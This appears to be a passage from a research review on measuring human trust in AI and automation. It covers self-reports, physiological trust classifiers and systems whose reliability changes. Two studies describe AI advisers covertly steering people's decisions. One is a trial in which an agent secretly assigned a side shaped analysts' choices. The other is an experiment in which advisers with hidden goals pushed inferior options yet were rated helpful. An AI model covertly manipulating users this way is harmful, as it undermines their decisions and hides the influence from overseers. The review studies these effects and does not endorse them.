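The other two experiments used textbook passages, which a program sorted into history and computer science while highlighting the five words that had most influenced its choice. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the program's choice and rated the highlighted words, and some also chose better words themselves. This time estimated accuracy rose in every round among 144 online workers. Among 94 students, who saw the passages in varying orders, it was higher in the third round than in the first. The type of feedback had no significant effect on trust or estimated accuracy in either experiment.

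Honeycutt and colleagues attribute the contrast to subjectivity. A face is either in the box or not, whereas people can reasonably disagree about which words matter, so choosing words may feel more like teaching than correcting. But estimates also rose among participants who gave no feedback, so giving feedback cannot be the whole explanation. The experiments also differed in material, length and pacing. Perhaps people got used to how the program sorted text. Honeycutt and colleagues also suggest something similar, that participants came to accept the program's reasoning.

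For measuring calibration, the fact that the estimates changed matters more than the direction of the change. A designer who saw only the estimates would have wrongly concluded that the image program was getting worse and the text program better. The change was small in the image task, where the round accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in estimates, and larger in the text tasks, at about 17 and 5 percent. The designer could not have used the trust ratings to correct this mistake, because participants gave them only once, at the end.

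### Analysts whose AI agent took sides by coin flip

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin), a randomised trial that compared experts' decisions with how they described those decisions. In the trial, 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent does the calculations in such work and the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

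The analysts had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Their task was to evaluate an advisory service for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend it to all farms or discontinue it. The cooperative's board wanted a productivity gain of about 3 to 4 percent. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the choices the analysts faced before making their recommendation:

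- **Outcome.** They could measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs.
- **Method.** They could compare how farms changed over time, or compare their levels directly and adjust for other differences.
- **Scope.** They could estimate the effect for enrolled farms or for the whole membership.
- **Weighting.** They could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more.

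Both options were defensible in every decision. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, without the analysts' knowledge. A coin flip also determined the agent's position on the final recommendation. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

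If the agent had had no influence, analysts would have matched the coin about half the time, but they matched it 86 percent of the time across the four analytical decisions. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, agreement ranged from 81 percent on scope to 92 percent on the outcome measure.

Some of that agreement was luck, because an analyst who would have chosen the same option anyway still matches the coin half the time. If the agent's position decided a share s of the choices, and nobody chose an option just to defy it, the expected agreement is

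s + (1 − s)/2.

Setting this equal to 0.86 gives s = 0.72. Herdağdelen and colleagues report the same figure from their planned analysis, in which the agent's support for an option raised the probability that an analyst chose it by 72 percentage points.

KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial, reports that in 77 percent of decisions the agent stated its side before the analyst took one. In 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Analysts had already expressed a preference in only 38 cases. Of these analysts, 60 percent switched when the agent disagreed with them and 6 percent when it agreed. One spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan, then accepted the agent's changes to it in a single line.

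The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Analysts recommended extending the service in 54 percent of cases when the agent favoured extension and in 36 percent when it did not. The estimated effect of 17 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). But the earlier choices largely determined the estimate that the analysts compared with the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four analytical decisions alone correctly predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or discontinue, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common recommendation.

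### What the analysts said about their choices

After the task, the analysts filled in a questionnaire without access to their conversation with the agent. They recalled most of their decisions correctly. When asked why they had picked one option over the other, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed the agent on all four analytical decisions reported an average confidence of 71 out of 100 in their conclusions, compared with 73 for the rest.

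Turner infers that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence. The trial supports this, but the 15 percent figure counts only analysts who mentioned the agent unprompted. They had to justify their choices, and people who justify a method with an argument from a textbook do not usually name the textbook. A direct question about where each argument came from might have produced a higher figure. The ownership ratings are better evidence that analysts underestimated the agent's part, but they concern the recommendation, where its direct influence was weakest.

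Stated trust in AI does not appear to have predicted which analysts deferred to the agent. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, lists it among several traits that did not reliably reduce the agent's influence, along with experience, education and self-rated expertise. This is weak evidence that trust and deference are unrelated. Analysts went against the agent in only about 28 of about 200 analytical decisions (86 percent agreement), too few to detect a modest relation. Trust in this agent's statistical judgement might also have predicted deference better than general trust in AI did.

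The trial does not by itself establish overtrust. When both options are defensible, an analyst who follows the agent has not chosen a wrong one. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. An analyst who considers two methods equally good can accept the one the agent suggests without lowering the quality of the work. Still, the analysts had reason to weigh the choices carefully, because each could move the estimate by several percentage points and the board's threshold was only 3 to 4 percent.

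Some evidence also suggests that the agent deserved a good deal of trust as a programmer. Another 11 analysts chose to work without it, and six of them made serious errors of method or code, compared with three of the 50 who used it. The 11 also took a median of 90 minutes, against 65 for those who used the agent. Since they were few and chose to work without it, the difference may partly reflect who they were. But it suggests why a single rating of trust in the agent would be hard to interpret. An analyst could reasonably trust its code and be too ready to adopt its preferences, and the rating would combine the two.

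The design limits how far the result generalizes. The agent had instructions to take a side, and the analysts all worked on one task with synthetic data. They knew the methods but were new to farming. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. But ordinary agents may not be neutral either. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. If many teams used it, they could reach similar conclusions and mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

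### When one option really was worse

Unlike the Anthropic trial, an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2026 had right answers. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues gave 233 people everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or responding to a fight with a friend. Each decision had four options, and the researchers designed one to be best. Participants rated the options before and after consulting an AI adviser. One version of the adviser was neutral, another had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option, and a third had the same goal along with established techniques of influence.

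The two advisers with hidden goals raised the odds that people preferred an inferior option roughly five- to eightfold. Most participants still called them helpful:

| Type of decision | Neutral adviser | Two advisers with hidden goals |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 97.5% | 86.8% and 78.9% |
| Emotional | 87.2% | 86.5% and 75.6% |

The ratings carried some information, since the neutral adviser scored highest in both kinds of decision. But the difference was as small as 0.7 points in one comparison, while the harmful advice moved preferences by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. A company that monitored its adviser through satisfaction ratings could easily miss this harm. Helpfulness is different from trustworthiness, and a bad adviser can still supply useful facts. Even so, these participants had relied on advice that did not deserve it, and most of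 their ratings did not reflect that.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) describes a study in which 20 professionals used the same AI agent for a data-science assessment that a large company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the assessment but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result. Participants thought aloud as they worked, so their accounts did not depend on memory. However, thinking aloud may encourage more careful checking, and if so, people working silently would catch fewer of the agent's mistakes.

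### The case for asking

This does not make behaviour a better measure of trust in general. Asking people is still the most direct way to measure an attitude, because they have evidence of it that an observer lacks. Behaviour also has causes besides trust. Kohn and colleagues point out that people may take a risk with a system as a gamble, without trusting it.

Walker and colleagues suggest another cause, perceived behavioural control over automation, which includes a driver's belief that they can take back control whenever they need to. A driver with little trust in a lane-keeping system may leave it switched on because they are sure they could correct any mistake in time. They would look trusting in a usage log, but not if asked whether they expect the car to stay in its lane. If their confidence in their own reactions is misplaced, the help they need is different from what a driver who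 overtrusts the car needs.

Questions also work where there is no behaviour to record. Researchers can ask people what they expect of a system before they first use it, or ask employees what they think of a system their employer requires them to use. Those employees may all rely on the system completely while their trust in it varies widely, and their behaviour would show the difference only when the requirement ended.

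In the Anthropic trial, analysts could report what they had chosen, and probably how confident they felt, but their explanations were a poor guide to what had caused their choices. Herdağdelen and colleagues measured that cause by randomising the agent's position, which no questionnaire could replace. A workplace that cannot run such a trial could still have analysts write down their preferred option before the agent gives its view, then count how often they switch and in which direction. It would also need to check whether each switch was justified, since good advice ought to change people's minds. Where no option is clearly right, the count would measure only the agent's influence. Asking analysts separately about the agent's code would show whether they trust that part of its work too.

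## Laboratory studies of brain, body and gaze signals

The analysts in the Anthropic trial could not say what had influenced them. Bodily signals seem to avoid that problem, because a sensor can record changes in a person's skin or brain that the person does not notice or describe. Programs trained to infer trust from such recordings often match the researchers' labels 70 to 85 percent of the time. How meaningful these scores are depends on how the researchers decided which moments counted as trust, whose recordings they used for the test, and how well the program could have done by guessing.

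### What each sensor records

EEG records voltages from the brain of around 100 millionths of a volt, which reflect the average activity of nearby brain cells. Researchers either average the brain's response to many similar events, such as a system's errors, or measure how strong its rhythms are at different frequencies. People should be more surprised by an error if they trust the system, and should pay more attention to a system they doubt. But the brain's rhythms also change with workload, fatigue and wakefulness, and blinks can obscure the slower ones. To avoid interference from blinks, Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference*, discarded all frequencies below 9.5 cycles per second, including the band they associate with working memory and mental fatigue.

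People cannot consciously control the sweating that raises skin conductance. Unease about a system may cause this sweating, but so may stress or mental effort. Heart rate and the variation in time between beats can also change when a system fails, but they also respond to stress, workload and drowsiness. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* (Stites, Matzen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of a self-driving golf cart in which heart measures agreed little with what people reported or did.

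Gaze has the clearest link to trust, because people who trust a system have less reason to watch it. Walker and colleagues cite a driving study in which drivers' reported trust was strongly related to how often they monitored the automation. Stites and colleagues describe a similar result for automated parking. But gaze also changes for reasons unrelated to trust, such as a busy crossing that draws a driver's eyes to the road or an absorbing phone game that draws them away from it.

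Cameras can also record facial movement. In *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Early Trust Prediction in Human-AI Interaction*, Shamszare and Choudhury (2025) used software that scores a face for seven expressions, such as fear and surprise, and 52 small movements, such as blinking. Doubt about a system may show in the face, but they note that facial movements also accompany confusion and mental effort.

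Expectations can change these signals before a system has done anything. In *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust* (2025), a study of automated driving, participants who had read that the risk was high were more aroused than the others at the start of the drive. According to the paper, this may reflect more cautious trust, but fear of an accident would look much the same.

### A trust classifier, step by step

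Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018) built what they describe in *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines* as the first trust sensor based on real-time bodily measurements. Participants imagined driving a car with an automatic obstacle detector. On each trial the detector reported an obstacle or a clear road, the participant pressed "trust" or "distrust", and the screen showed whether that choice was correct. The detector was always right in one block of trials and right half the time in another. Some participants had the reliable block first and others the faulty one. The analysis covers the first 40 trials from each of 45 participants.

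To train a classifier, Akash and colleagues labelled all data from the reliable block as trust and all data from the faulty block as distrust, whichever button the participant had pressed. They justified this with an online version of the task, in which people on average trusted the reliable detector and distrusted the faulty one.

Next they cut the recording between each report and the participant's response into one-second windows, each overlapping the next by half. This gave about 129 windows per person. For each window they calculated 149 features, two from skin conductance and the rest from EEG, such as the strength of one rhythm at one electrode. That is too many features for so few windows, so they shortened the list. A general version of the sensor used 12 features that worked well across 33 of the participants. A customised version used a different set for each person, averaging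 about four features.

Both versions used a separate classifier for each participant. It modelled the trust and distrust windows as two clouds of points and assigned each new window to the more probable cloud. Akash and colleagues randomly divided each person's windows into five parts, trained the classifier on four and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this with 10,000 different divisions. Average accuracy was 71 percent with the general features and 79 percent with the customised ones, though individual results ranged from about 55 to 100 percent. The published error rates imply that 55 to 59 percent of the windows came from the faulty block, so labelling every window "distrust" would have been correct that often.

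The classifier would probably be less accurate in ordinary use. Neighbouring windows share half their data, so dividing them randomly puts parts of the training examples into the test set. Each participant also finished one block before starting the other, so anything that drifted over the session, such as fatigue or electrode contact, could distinguish the blocks even if trust didn't change. Varying the order between participants doesn't solve this when each has their own classifier. Finally, Akash and colleagues chose the customised features for their accuracy on the same data they used to report accuracy, so part of the gain from 71 to 79 percent may be luck.

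The general features were given a better test, on 12 participants whose data had not been used to choose them. They worked about as well for these participants (73 percent) as for the 33 whose data had been used (71 percent).

Even a real difference between the blocks might not reflect a difference in trust. In the faulty block, participants could only guess, and they saw on the screen that they were wrong about half the time, so they may have been frustrated or trying harder. Akash and colleagues note that earlier studies linked the brain regions in their model to difficult problems, anxiety and mental workload. They take this as support for the model, but it fits frustration or extra effort equally well.

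The classifier misclassified trust as distrust more often than distrust as trust. Akash and colleagues argue that this would do little harm, because a system that used the sensor would aim to increase trust. If the aim is to calibrate trust, however, these errors could do considerable harm, because the system would keep reassuring people who already trust it enough or too much.

### Where the labels come from

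Labelling recordings by the detector's reliability assumes that everyone's trust is calibrated. If someone kept trusting the faulty detector, their recordings would still be labelled "distrust", and the classifier would learn to treat bodily signs of overtrust as distrust. The classifier might identify which detector a person is using, but designers can find that out more easily by testing the detector.

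Labels from self-reports avoid this assumption but are subject to the errors of questionnaires. In *PPTP* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2025), 30 people took turns with a robot arm to build a structure from ten blocks. They rated their trust after each block, and the researchers assumed that it stayed constant until the next rating. Participants saw the blocks directly in the easiest version, only through cameras in a harder one, and through upside-down camera images in the hardest. Trust and workload were both lowest in the easiest version and highest in the hardest, so a program could have matched many of the trust ratings by detecting workload. Varying the robot's reliability and the difficulty of the view independently would help to separate trust from workload, and some driving studies try to estimate both together.

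Shamszare and Choudhury had 60 participants use an app for assessing attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and labelled their recordings by whether they followed a recommendation from an AI or a human. This label measures reliance, and it also depends on what participants thought of the human. A participant who had little trust in either adviser but liked the AI's advice better would be labelled as trusting the AI.

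### How little more body signals add

Guo and colleagues trained programs to classify trust as low, medium or high from skin conductance, heart activity and the electrical activity of the shoulder muscles. They also measured performance by how far each block sat from the centre of its support, giving more weight to higher and more recent blocks. Their results show what each kind of information contributed:

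| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Shoulder muscles | 70.4% |
| Performance | 73.1% |
| Heart and skin conductance | 75.3% |
| Heart | 77.1% |
| Skin conductance | 77.3% |
| All body signals | 78.5% |
| Heart and performance | 78.8% |
| All body signals and performance | 81.1% |

Using all the body signals instead of skin conductance alone raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points, which removed about one error in 19. The gain was probably small partly because the signals share causes such as workload. Heart activity and skin conductance together did worse than either did alone. Adding performance to the body signals raised accuracy by 2.6 points. Heart activity plus performance did slightly better than all the body signals without performance.

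This suggests that designers would gain more from adding a different kind of evidence, such as performance information, than from adding another body sensor. But performance information describes how the construction is going, not how the person feels about it. If a program is trained on data in which people usually trust a robot less when the blocks are unstable, it will tend to predict low trust whenever the blocks wobble, even for someone who has not noticed. The program may therefore be least accurate for people whose trust is miscalibrated, although its average accuracy improves.

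In Shamszare and Choudhury's study, adding a second signal did not raise accuracy on the test cases. Using recordings from three to six seconds before each decision, the program they selected for faces classified 10 of 12 test cases correctly, the one for skin conductance classified nine, and the combined program classified 10. The combined program ranked the cases better by how likely they were to involve trust in the AI, and it was somewhat more accurate during cross-validation (81 percent against 77 percent for faces). Twelve cases are too few to establish whether either gain was real. Three other programs that used only faces got 11 right, even though they had done worse than the selected face program in cross-validation.

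### Scores that guessing can nearly match

The participant had chosen the AI in eight of those 12 test cases, so always answering "AI" would have been right 67 percent of the time. Shamszare and Choudhury instead list a baseline of 33 percent, the score for always answering "human". A program with a true accuracy of 67 percent would get at least 10 of 12 cases right about 18 percent of the time, so their best result is weak evidence that the signals predict trust.

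A larger driving study has a similar weakness. For *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (2022), Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues recorded gaze, heart activity and skin conductance from 59 people in a simulator. Participants played Tetris while the car drove itself, and took control when they received a takeover request. Some received a request whenever one was needed, some received false alarms, and others received no request at four of eight hazards. Every 25 seconds, participants rated their trust from 0 to 10. False alarms did not lower trust, so Ayoub and colleagues left that group out when they trained their programs.

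The best program distinguished ratings of 5 or more from lower ones with 81.6 percent accuracy, compared with 78.3 percent for always answering "trust", since 1,745 of the 2,229 ratings were 5 or more. The paper emphasises the F1 score, which combines the share of "trust" answers that were right with the share of high ratings that the program identified. The program's F1 score was 89.1 percent, compared with 87.8 percent for always answering "trust". The published figures also imply that the program identified less than a third of the low ratings, so a designer relying on it would usually miss drivers who had stopped trusting the car.

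Ayoub and colleagues also trained a program on equal numbers of high and low ratings. It scored 74.8 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. This result is better evidence that the signals carried information about the ratings, and is fairer to compare with other studies.

| Study | Source of labels | Tested on new people? | Best average accuracy | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
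| Akash and colleagues | Detector's reliability | Only the choice of general features | 79% | 55–59% |
| Ayoub and colleagues | Rating every 25 seconds | Not reported | 81.6% | 78.3% |
| Guo and colleagues | Rating after each block | Not reported | 81.1% | Not reported |
| Shamszare and Choudhury | Choice of AI or human advice | Apparently, 12 people | 83% | 67% |

None of the four studies tested a trained program on a different task. Shamszare and Choudhury had as many decisions as participants, so their 12 test cases probably came from people whose data had not been used to train the program. Guo and colleagues do not report how common each trust level was in their data. Guessing would score 33 percent if the three levels were equally common, but always guessing the most common level would score higher if one level dominated.

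### Brain responses to another's mistakes

Stites and colleagues tested whether the brain responds differently to an error when the system that makes it is more reliable. Their 24 participants did a version of the flanker task, identifying a letter while ignoring the letters on either side, and also watched a simulated program identify single letters. The program was right 60 percent of the time in some blocks and 90 percent in others. After each block, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 5.

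About a fifth of a second after the program answered, participants' brains responded differently to errors than to correct answers, at every level of reliability. A later response, after half a second or more, was larger for errors by the program that was 90 percent reliable. Stites and colleagues interpret this later response as surprise at a rare event. They state that no known brain response is specific to trust in automation.

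The brain responses were only weakly linked to reported trust. Stites and colleagues correlated three responses with trust ratings in four kinds of block, and only one of the 12 correlations was significant. In one of the 60 percent blocks, people with a smaller late response reported more trust (r = −0.49), even though the more trusted of the two programs produced the larger response. A designer who took a large response as a sign of trust would rank the programs correctly but would tend to rank the people in that block in the wrong order. With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed modest correlations in the other blocks.

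The ratings were more informative in one respect, because they had some functional specificity. In that same block, the program was right 80 percent of the time for one letter and 40 percent for the other. Participants rated it as more trustworthy on its better letter, but their brain responses to errors did not differ between the letters.

Participants also had nothing at stake and made no decision based on the program's answers, as Stites and colleagues acknowledge. Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability, so the experiment may have measured what people expected of the program more than their trust in it.

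### New people and new tasks

A signal that differs between two conditions in a laboratory may still be useless as a measure of trust elsewhere. Bales and colleagues used only one task, so they did not test their argument that EEG should carry over between tasks better than behaviour, which depends on the task. Ten students supervised a simulated robot arm that placed equipment on the International Space Station with an accuracy of 90 or 30 percent, and moved a slider whenever their trust changed. Models based on how activity at different electrodes rose and fell together usually predicted the slider's position better than models based on the strength of the brain rhythms. But they fitted a separate model to each student and tested it on randomly chosen moments from the same hour. One student reported their trust only 66 times, which is few for a model with 30 features.

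Qin and colleagues tested ten people over four days, with a different version of the satellite system each day. They tested the model on whole periods of work left out of training, which avoids the problem of overlapping windows. However, the training data included other periods with the same person and the same version of the system, usually from the same day. The results therefore cannot show how the model would perform for a new user or system, and Qin and colleagues limit their claims accordingly.

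*Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) uses a stricter design. Participants read health information labelled as written by professionals or by AI, regardless of who had written it. Sensors recorded their heart activity, skin conductance, skin temperature and gaze, and a questionnaire supplied the trust scores. The researchers trained each model on all participants but one and tested it on the one left out. This shows whether a model works for people it wasn't trained on, but only when they do the same task.

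Differences between experiments give some reason to doubt that models would transfer to new tasks. In Ayoub and colleagues' simulator study, higher skin conductance was associated with more trust, but in an earlier driving study they cite, it was associated with less. They suggest that participants who trusted the car may have enjoyed Tetris more and sweated from excitement. If so, a model would classify that excitement as trust if trained on their data, but as distrust if trained on data from the earlier study.

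Brain responses also differed between experiments with similar designs. In 2018 de Visser and colleagues had people watch a simulated program do a flanker task with arrows. People who trusted the program more had a larger early brain response to its errors. Stites and colleagues used letters and looked for the same correlation, but did not find it. They suspect that the change from arrows to letters altered how people processed the program's answers. If so, it would be risky to apply a brain measure from a laboratory task to driving or medicine without testing it there first.

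### The case for continuous measurement

Supporters of these methods reply that sensors can monitor people continuously, without the interruptions of repeated ratings. Stites and colleagues add that ratings make people conscious of their own trust, whereas the brain responds to a system's errors automatically. Akash and colleagues hope to detect distrust people cannot easily put into words. A signal that arrives every second might also give a system time to respond to a drop in trust before the person acts.

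Current methods only partly achieve these advantages. Training a program on self-reports still requires interrupting people to collect them, and a personalized program requires this for every new user. Brain responses like those in the flanker study become visible only when researchers average many events whose timing they know, and Stites and colleagues still lost about a fifth of their trials to blinks, movement and other noise. Qin and colleagues designed their model to follow trust over time, but when they measured its accuracy, they used EEG from after each moment as well as before it. They note that a live system could use a version limited to past data, but their published accuracy does not show how well that version would work.

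Gaze tracking is easier to justify because it can be useful without measuring trust. If a driver hasn't looked at the road for several seconds, the car can warn them regardless of whether the cause is overtrust, a phone or a crying child. Knowing the cause is necessary only for a longer-term remedy, such as teaching the driver where the system fails.

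## Experiments in which the system's reliability changes

Even an attentive driver can judge an automated car only by its past performance, which becomes outdated when the car gets better or worse. People may then fail to notice the change, or they may notice errors and follow the system anyway. These failures need different remedies, and experiments that vary a system's reliability can sometimes show which one occurred.

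### Physicians with a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl et al., 2026) reports an experiment with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw each one displayed as a graph, and classified it as normal or abnormal with an AI's advice. They read beforehand that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its advice so that its accuracy fell with each block of ten recordings, from 90 percent to 60, 50 and finally 0 percent. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the graph of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction.

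| Measure | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the AI | 90% | 0% |
| Accuracy of physicians using it | 81% | 58% |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.40 | 3.03 |
| Confidence in own diagnosis (1 to 5) | 3.39 | 3.04 |

Trust fell by less than a tenth of the scale's range while the AI went from usually right to always wrong. In the last block, participants had to reject the AI's advice to make a correct diagnosis, and they did so in 58 percent of cases. In the first block, by contrast, they rejected enough good advice to do worse than the AI alone.

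Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. These counts are approximate, because the two researchers who coded the written answers agreed only moderately at first. Still, many participants must have repeatedly rejected the AI's recommendations without concluding that it had broken down.

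Some arithmetic suggests how that can happen. Suppose a physician is right 80 percent of the time unaided, an invented figure, and believes that the AI is right 96 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the probability that the AI is right when they disagree is

(0.96 × 0.2) / (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) = 0.86.

The physician could therefore reasonably blame themselves for any single disagreement, and can detect the malfunction only by counting disagreements over several cases. An AI with 96 percent accuracy would disagree with them in about two cases out of ten, while the AI in the last block would disagree in about eight.

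Schlicker and colleagues found signs of such self-blame. Half the participants made a diagnosis before seeing each recommendation. The accuracy of these diagnoses did not change significantly across the blocks, but participants' confidence in them fell, and did so sooner than their trust in the AI. Both ratings in the table fell by about the same amount, so Lee and Moray's rule of trust minus self-confidence would predict almost no change in reliance. The comparison is rough because the two scales are worded differently, but it suggests that users' growing self-doubt can hide a system's decline.

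The researchers expected the initial diagnosis to help participants catch the AI's errors, as similar techniques have in other trials, but it did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who judged first were right in 52 percent of cases, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the advice immediately. The published averages and spreads imply a p-value of about 0.09 for this difference, so it is safer to conclude that judging first did not help than that it did harm. Since unaided accuracy had not declined, participants who judged first must often have reached the right diagnosis and then switched to the AI's wrong one.

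Everyone went through the blocks in the same order, so fatigue may have contributed to the falling ratings. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of the wrong advice in the last block from that of the mismatched graphs.

### How people learn a system's reliability

Schlicker and colleagues describe no feedback on whether a diagnosis was right, so the physicians had to infer the AI's errors from their own judgement. Immediate feedback makes it easier to see how people use a track record. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, analysed three experiments with 240 students. The students classified ships on a simulated surveillance display, received a recommendation from an automated aid, and then learned whether it was right. After each of 120 or 160 ships, they estimated the probability that the aid's next classification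 would be correct. The aid's reliability changed without warning in seven of the eight conditions. In two of these, it switched between 95 and 55 percent every 40 ships.

On average, the students' estimates moved towards the aid's true reliability but lagged behind it. Strickland and colleagues fitted several learning models to each student's estimates and penalised models with more adjustable parameters. A model that counted all past outcomes equally did poorly. The best model in seven of the eight conditions keeps two running averages, one slow and one fast. It normally uses the slow average as the student's estimate, but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold.

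In one condition, the fitted values gave each new outcome an average weight of 0.03 in the slow average and 0.35 in the fast one, with a threshold of 0.30. Suppose both averages stand at 0.90 and the aid then makes two errors followed by a correct classification:

| Latest outcome | Slow average | Fast average | Person's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Error | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
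| Correct | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The estimate drops sharply after two errors in a row, and a single success restores it. A designer who happened to ask after the second error would find severe distrust, even though the person's slower-changing impression of the system had hardly shifted.

No single model described everyone. For 83 percent of the students, one model clearly did better than the rest. The following table gives the largest share of these students that each of the main models accounted for in any condition:

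| How the estimate changes | Largest share |
|---|---|
| Follows a slow and a fast running average | 48% |
| Does not change | 47% |
| Jumps occasionally, when the old estimate seems wrong | 37% |
| Reflects one remembered outcome, usually a recent one | 26% |
| Follows one running average | 22% |
| Reflects either the latest outcome or the overall average | 17% |
| Counts all outcomes equally | 9% |

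Students most often kept the same estimate in a condition where the aid's reliability dropped from 90 to 70 percent for 40 ships and then recovered. They knew from the instructions that the aid had been 90 percent reliable in the past, and anyone who kept to that figure was right for three quarters of the session. Some may also have stopped paying attention.

This variety is a problem for programs that infer trust from a system's history, because any single updating rule will fit some users but misestimate the trust of others. The equal tally performed poorly, which is also evidence against models that ignore the order of events, such as Guo and Yang's. However, their model gives failures more weight than successes, and Strickland and colleagues did not test that version.

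The students had only one task, and Strickland and colleagues suggest that busier operators might stop updating their estimates altogether. The slider also returned to 50 percent before every answer, which may have pulled estimates towards the middle. The students estimated only reliability, which is just one of the beliefs that trust depends on.

### Ratings and behaviour that move separately

Trust ratings can stay about the same when reliability changes. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, 80 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange, saw an automated aid's answer, and could then change their own. Across 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 percent for half the participants and fell from 100 to 50 percent for the others. Trust ratings did not change significantly in either group. Yet participants switched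 to the aid's answer somewhat more often as the aid improved and somewhat less often as it got worse. The difference between these two trends was significant, although neither trend was significant alone.

Participants could have followed the aid more often when it was more reliable without noticing that its reliability had changed. An accurate aid contradicts people mainly when they have misread the image, and they may be readier to change those answers because they feel less sure of them. A poor aid also contradicts people when they are right, and they may then feel more confident.

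The aid's starting reliability may matter too. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, used a similar task and found that trust fell even when the aid improved from 50 to 100 percent, but rose when the aid started at 70 percent. Perhaps people who first used the aid when it was no better than chance stopped paying attention to whether it improved.

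In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) gave people difficult robot-handling scenarios with periods of low reliability at different points. The drops in reliability affected people's trust, when and how often they switched the robot's level of autonomy, and how they rated their own performance. Trust was more closely related to people's own actions than to the robot's performance.

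In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust*, Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues (2013) measured trust while people worked with the robot. Early failures lowered trust during the run, but the usual questionnaire at the end hid this loss.

Feedback after every case can bring behaviour closer to what a system deserves. In the experiment reported by Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, 89 people estimated the proportions of blue and orange in a display, saw a recommendation, revised their estimate, and then learned the answer. The averaging in the title combines a person's own estimate with the advice, and has nothing to do with averaging past outcomes. Love and colleagues measured the weight that people gave to advice as

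(revised estimate − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate),

which is 0 if people ignore the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely. The advice was accurate at first, then poor for 20 trials, then accurate again.

The best weight depends on how large each source's errors are. If people's errors are independent of the errors in the advice, and neither source is biased, it equals

variance of own errors / (variance of own errors + variance of advice errors).

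Love and colleagues do not report this ideal, but their figures for average error allow a rough calculation, assuming that people's own errors follow a bell curve:

| Quality of advice | Average error of first estimate | Average error of advice | Weight people gave | Ideal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.57 | about 0.95 |
| Poor | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.32 | about 0.29 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 | about 0.94 |

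By this standard, people gave poor advice roughly the weight it deserved but gave accurate advice far too little. The poor phase also caused a lasting drop in people's use of the advice. As a result, their revised estimates were worse at the end than at the beginning, even though their first estimates were better.

Participants needed feedback to adjust how much weight they gave the advice. On the first poor recommendation, before they could learn that it was wrong, the weight was still 0.50, compared with 0.59 on the previous trial.

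### Patient outcomes that contradicted the AI

Feedback does not correct a mistake if people use it to make the wrong comparison. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether 223 physicians would learn from outcomes that contradicted an AI. The AI was wrong throughout the paper's two experiments, but the evidence against it grew with every patient.

Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. The AI had labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels had no bearing on how patients responded. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether the patient recovered. In the first experiment, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, 70 percent recovered with or without the drug, which had no effect. At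 the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each labelled group from 0 to 100.

| Result | "High sensitivity" | "Low sensitivity" |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
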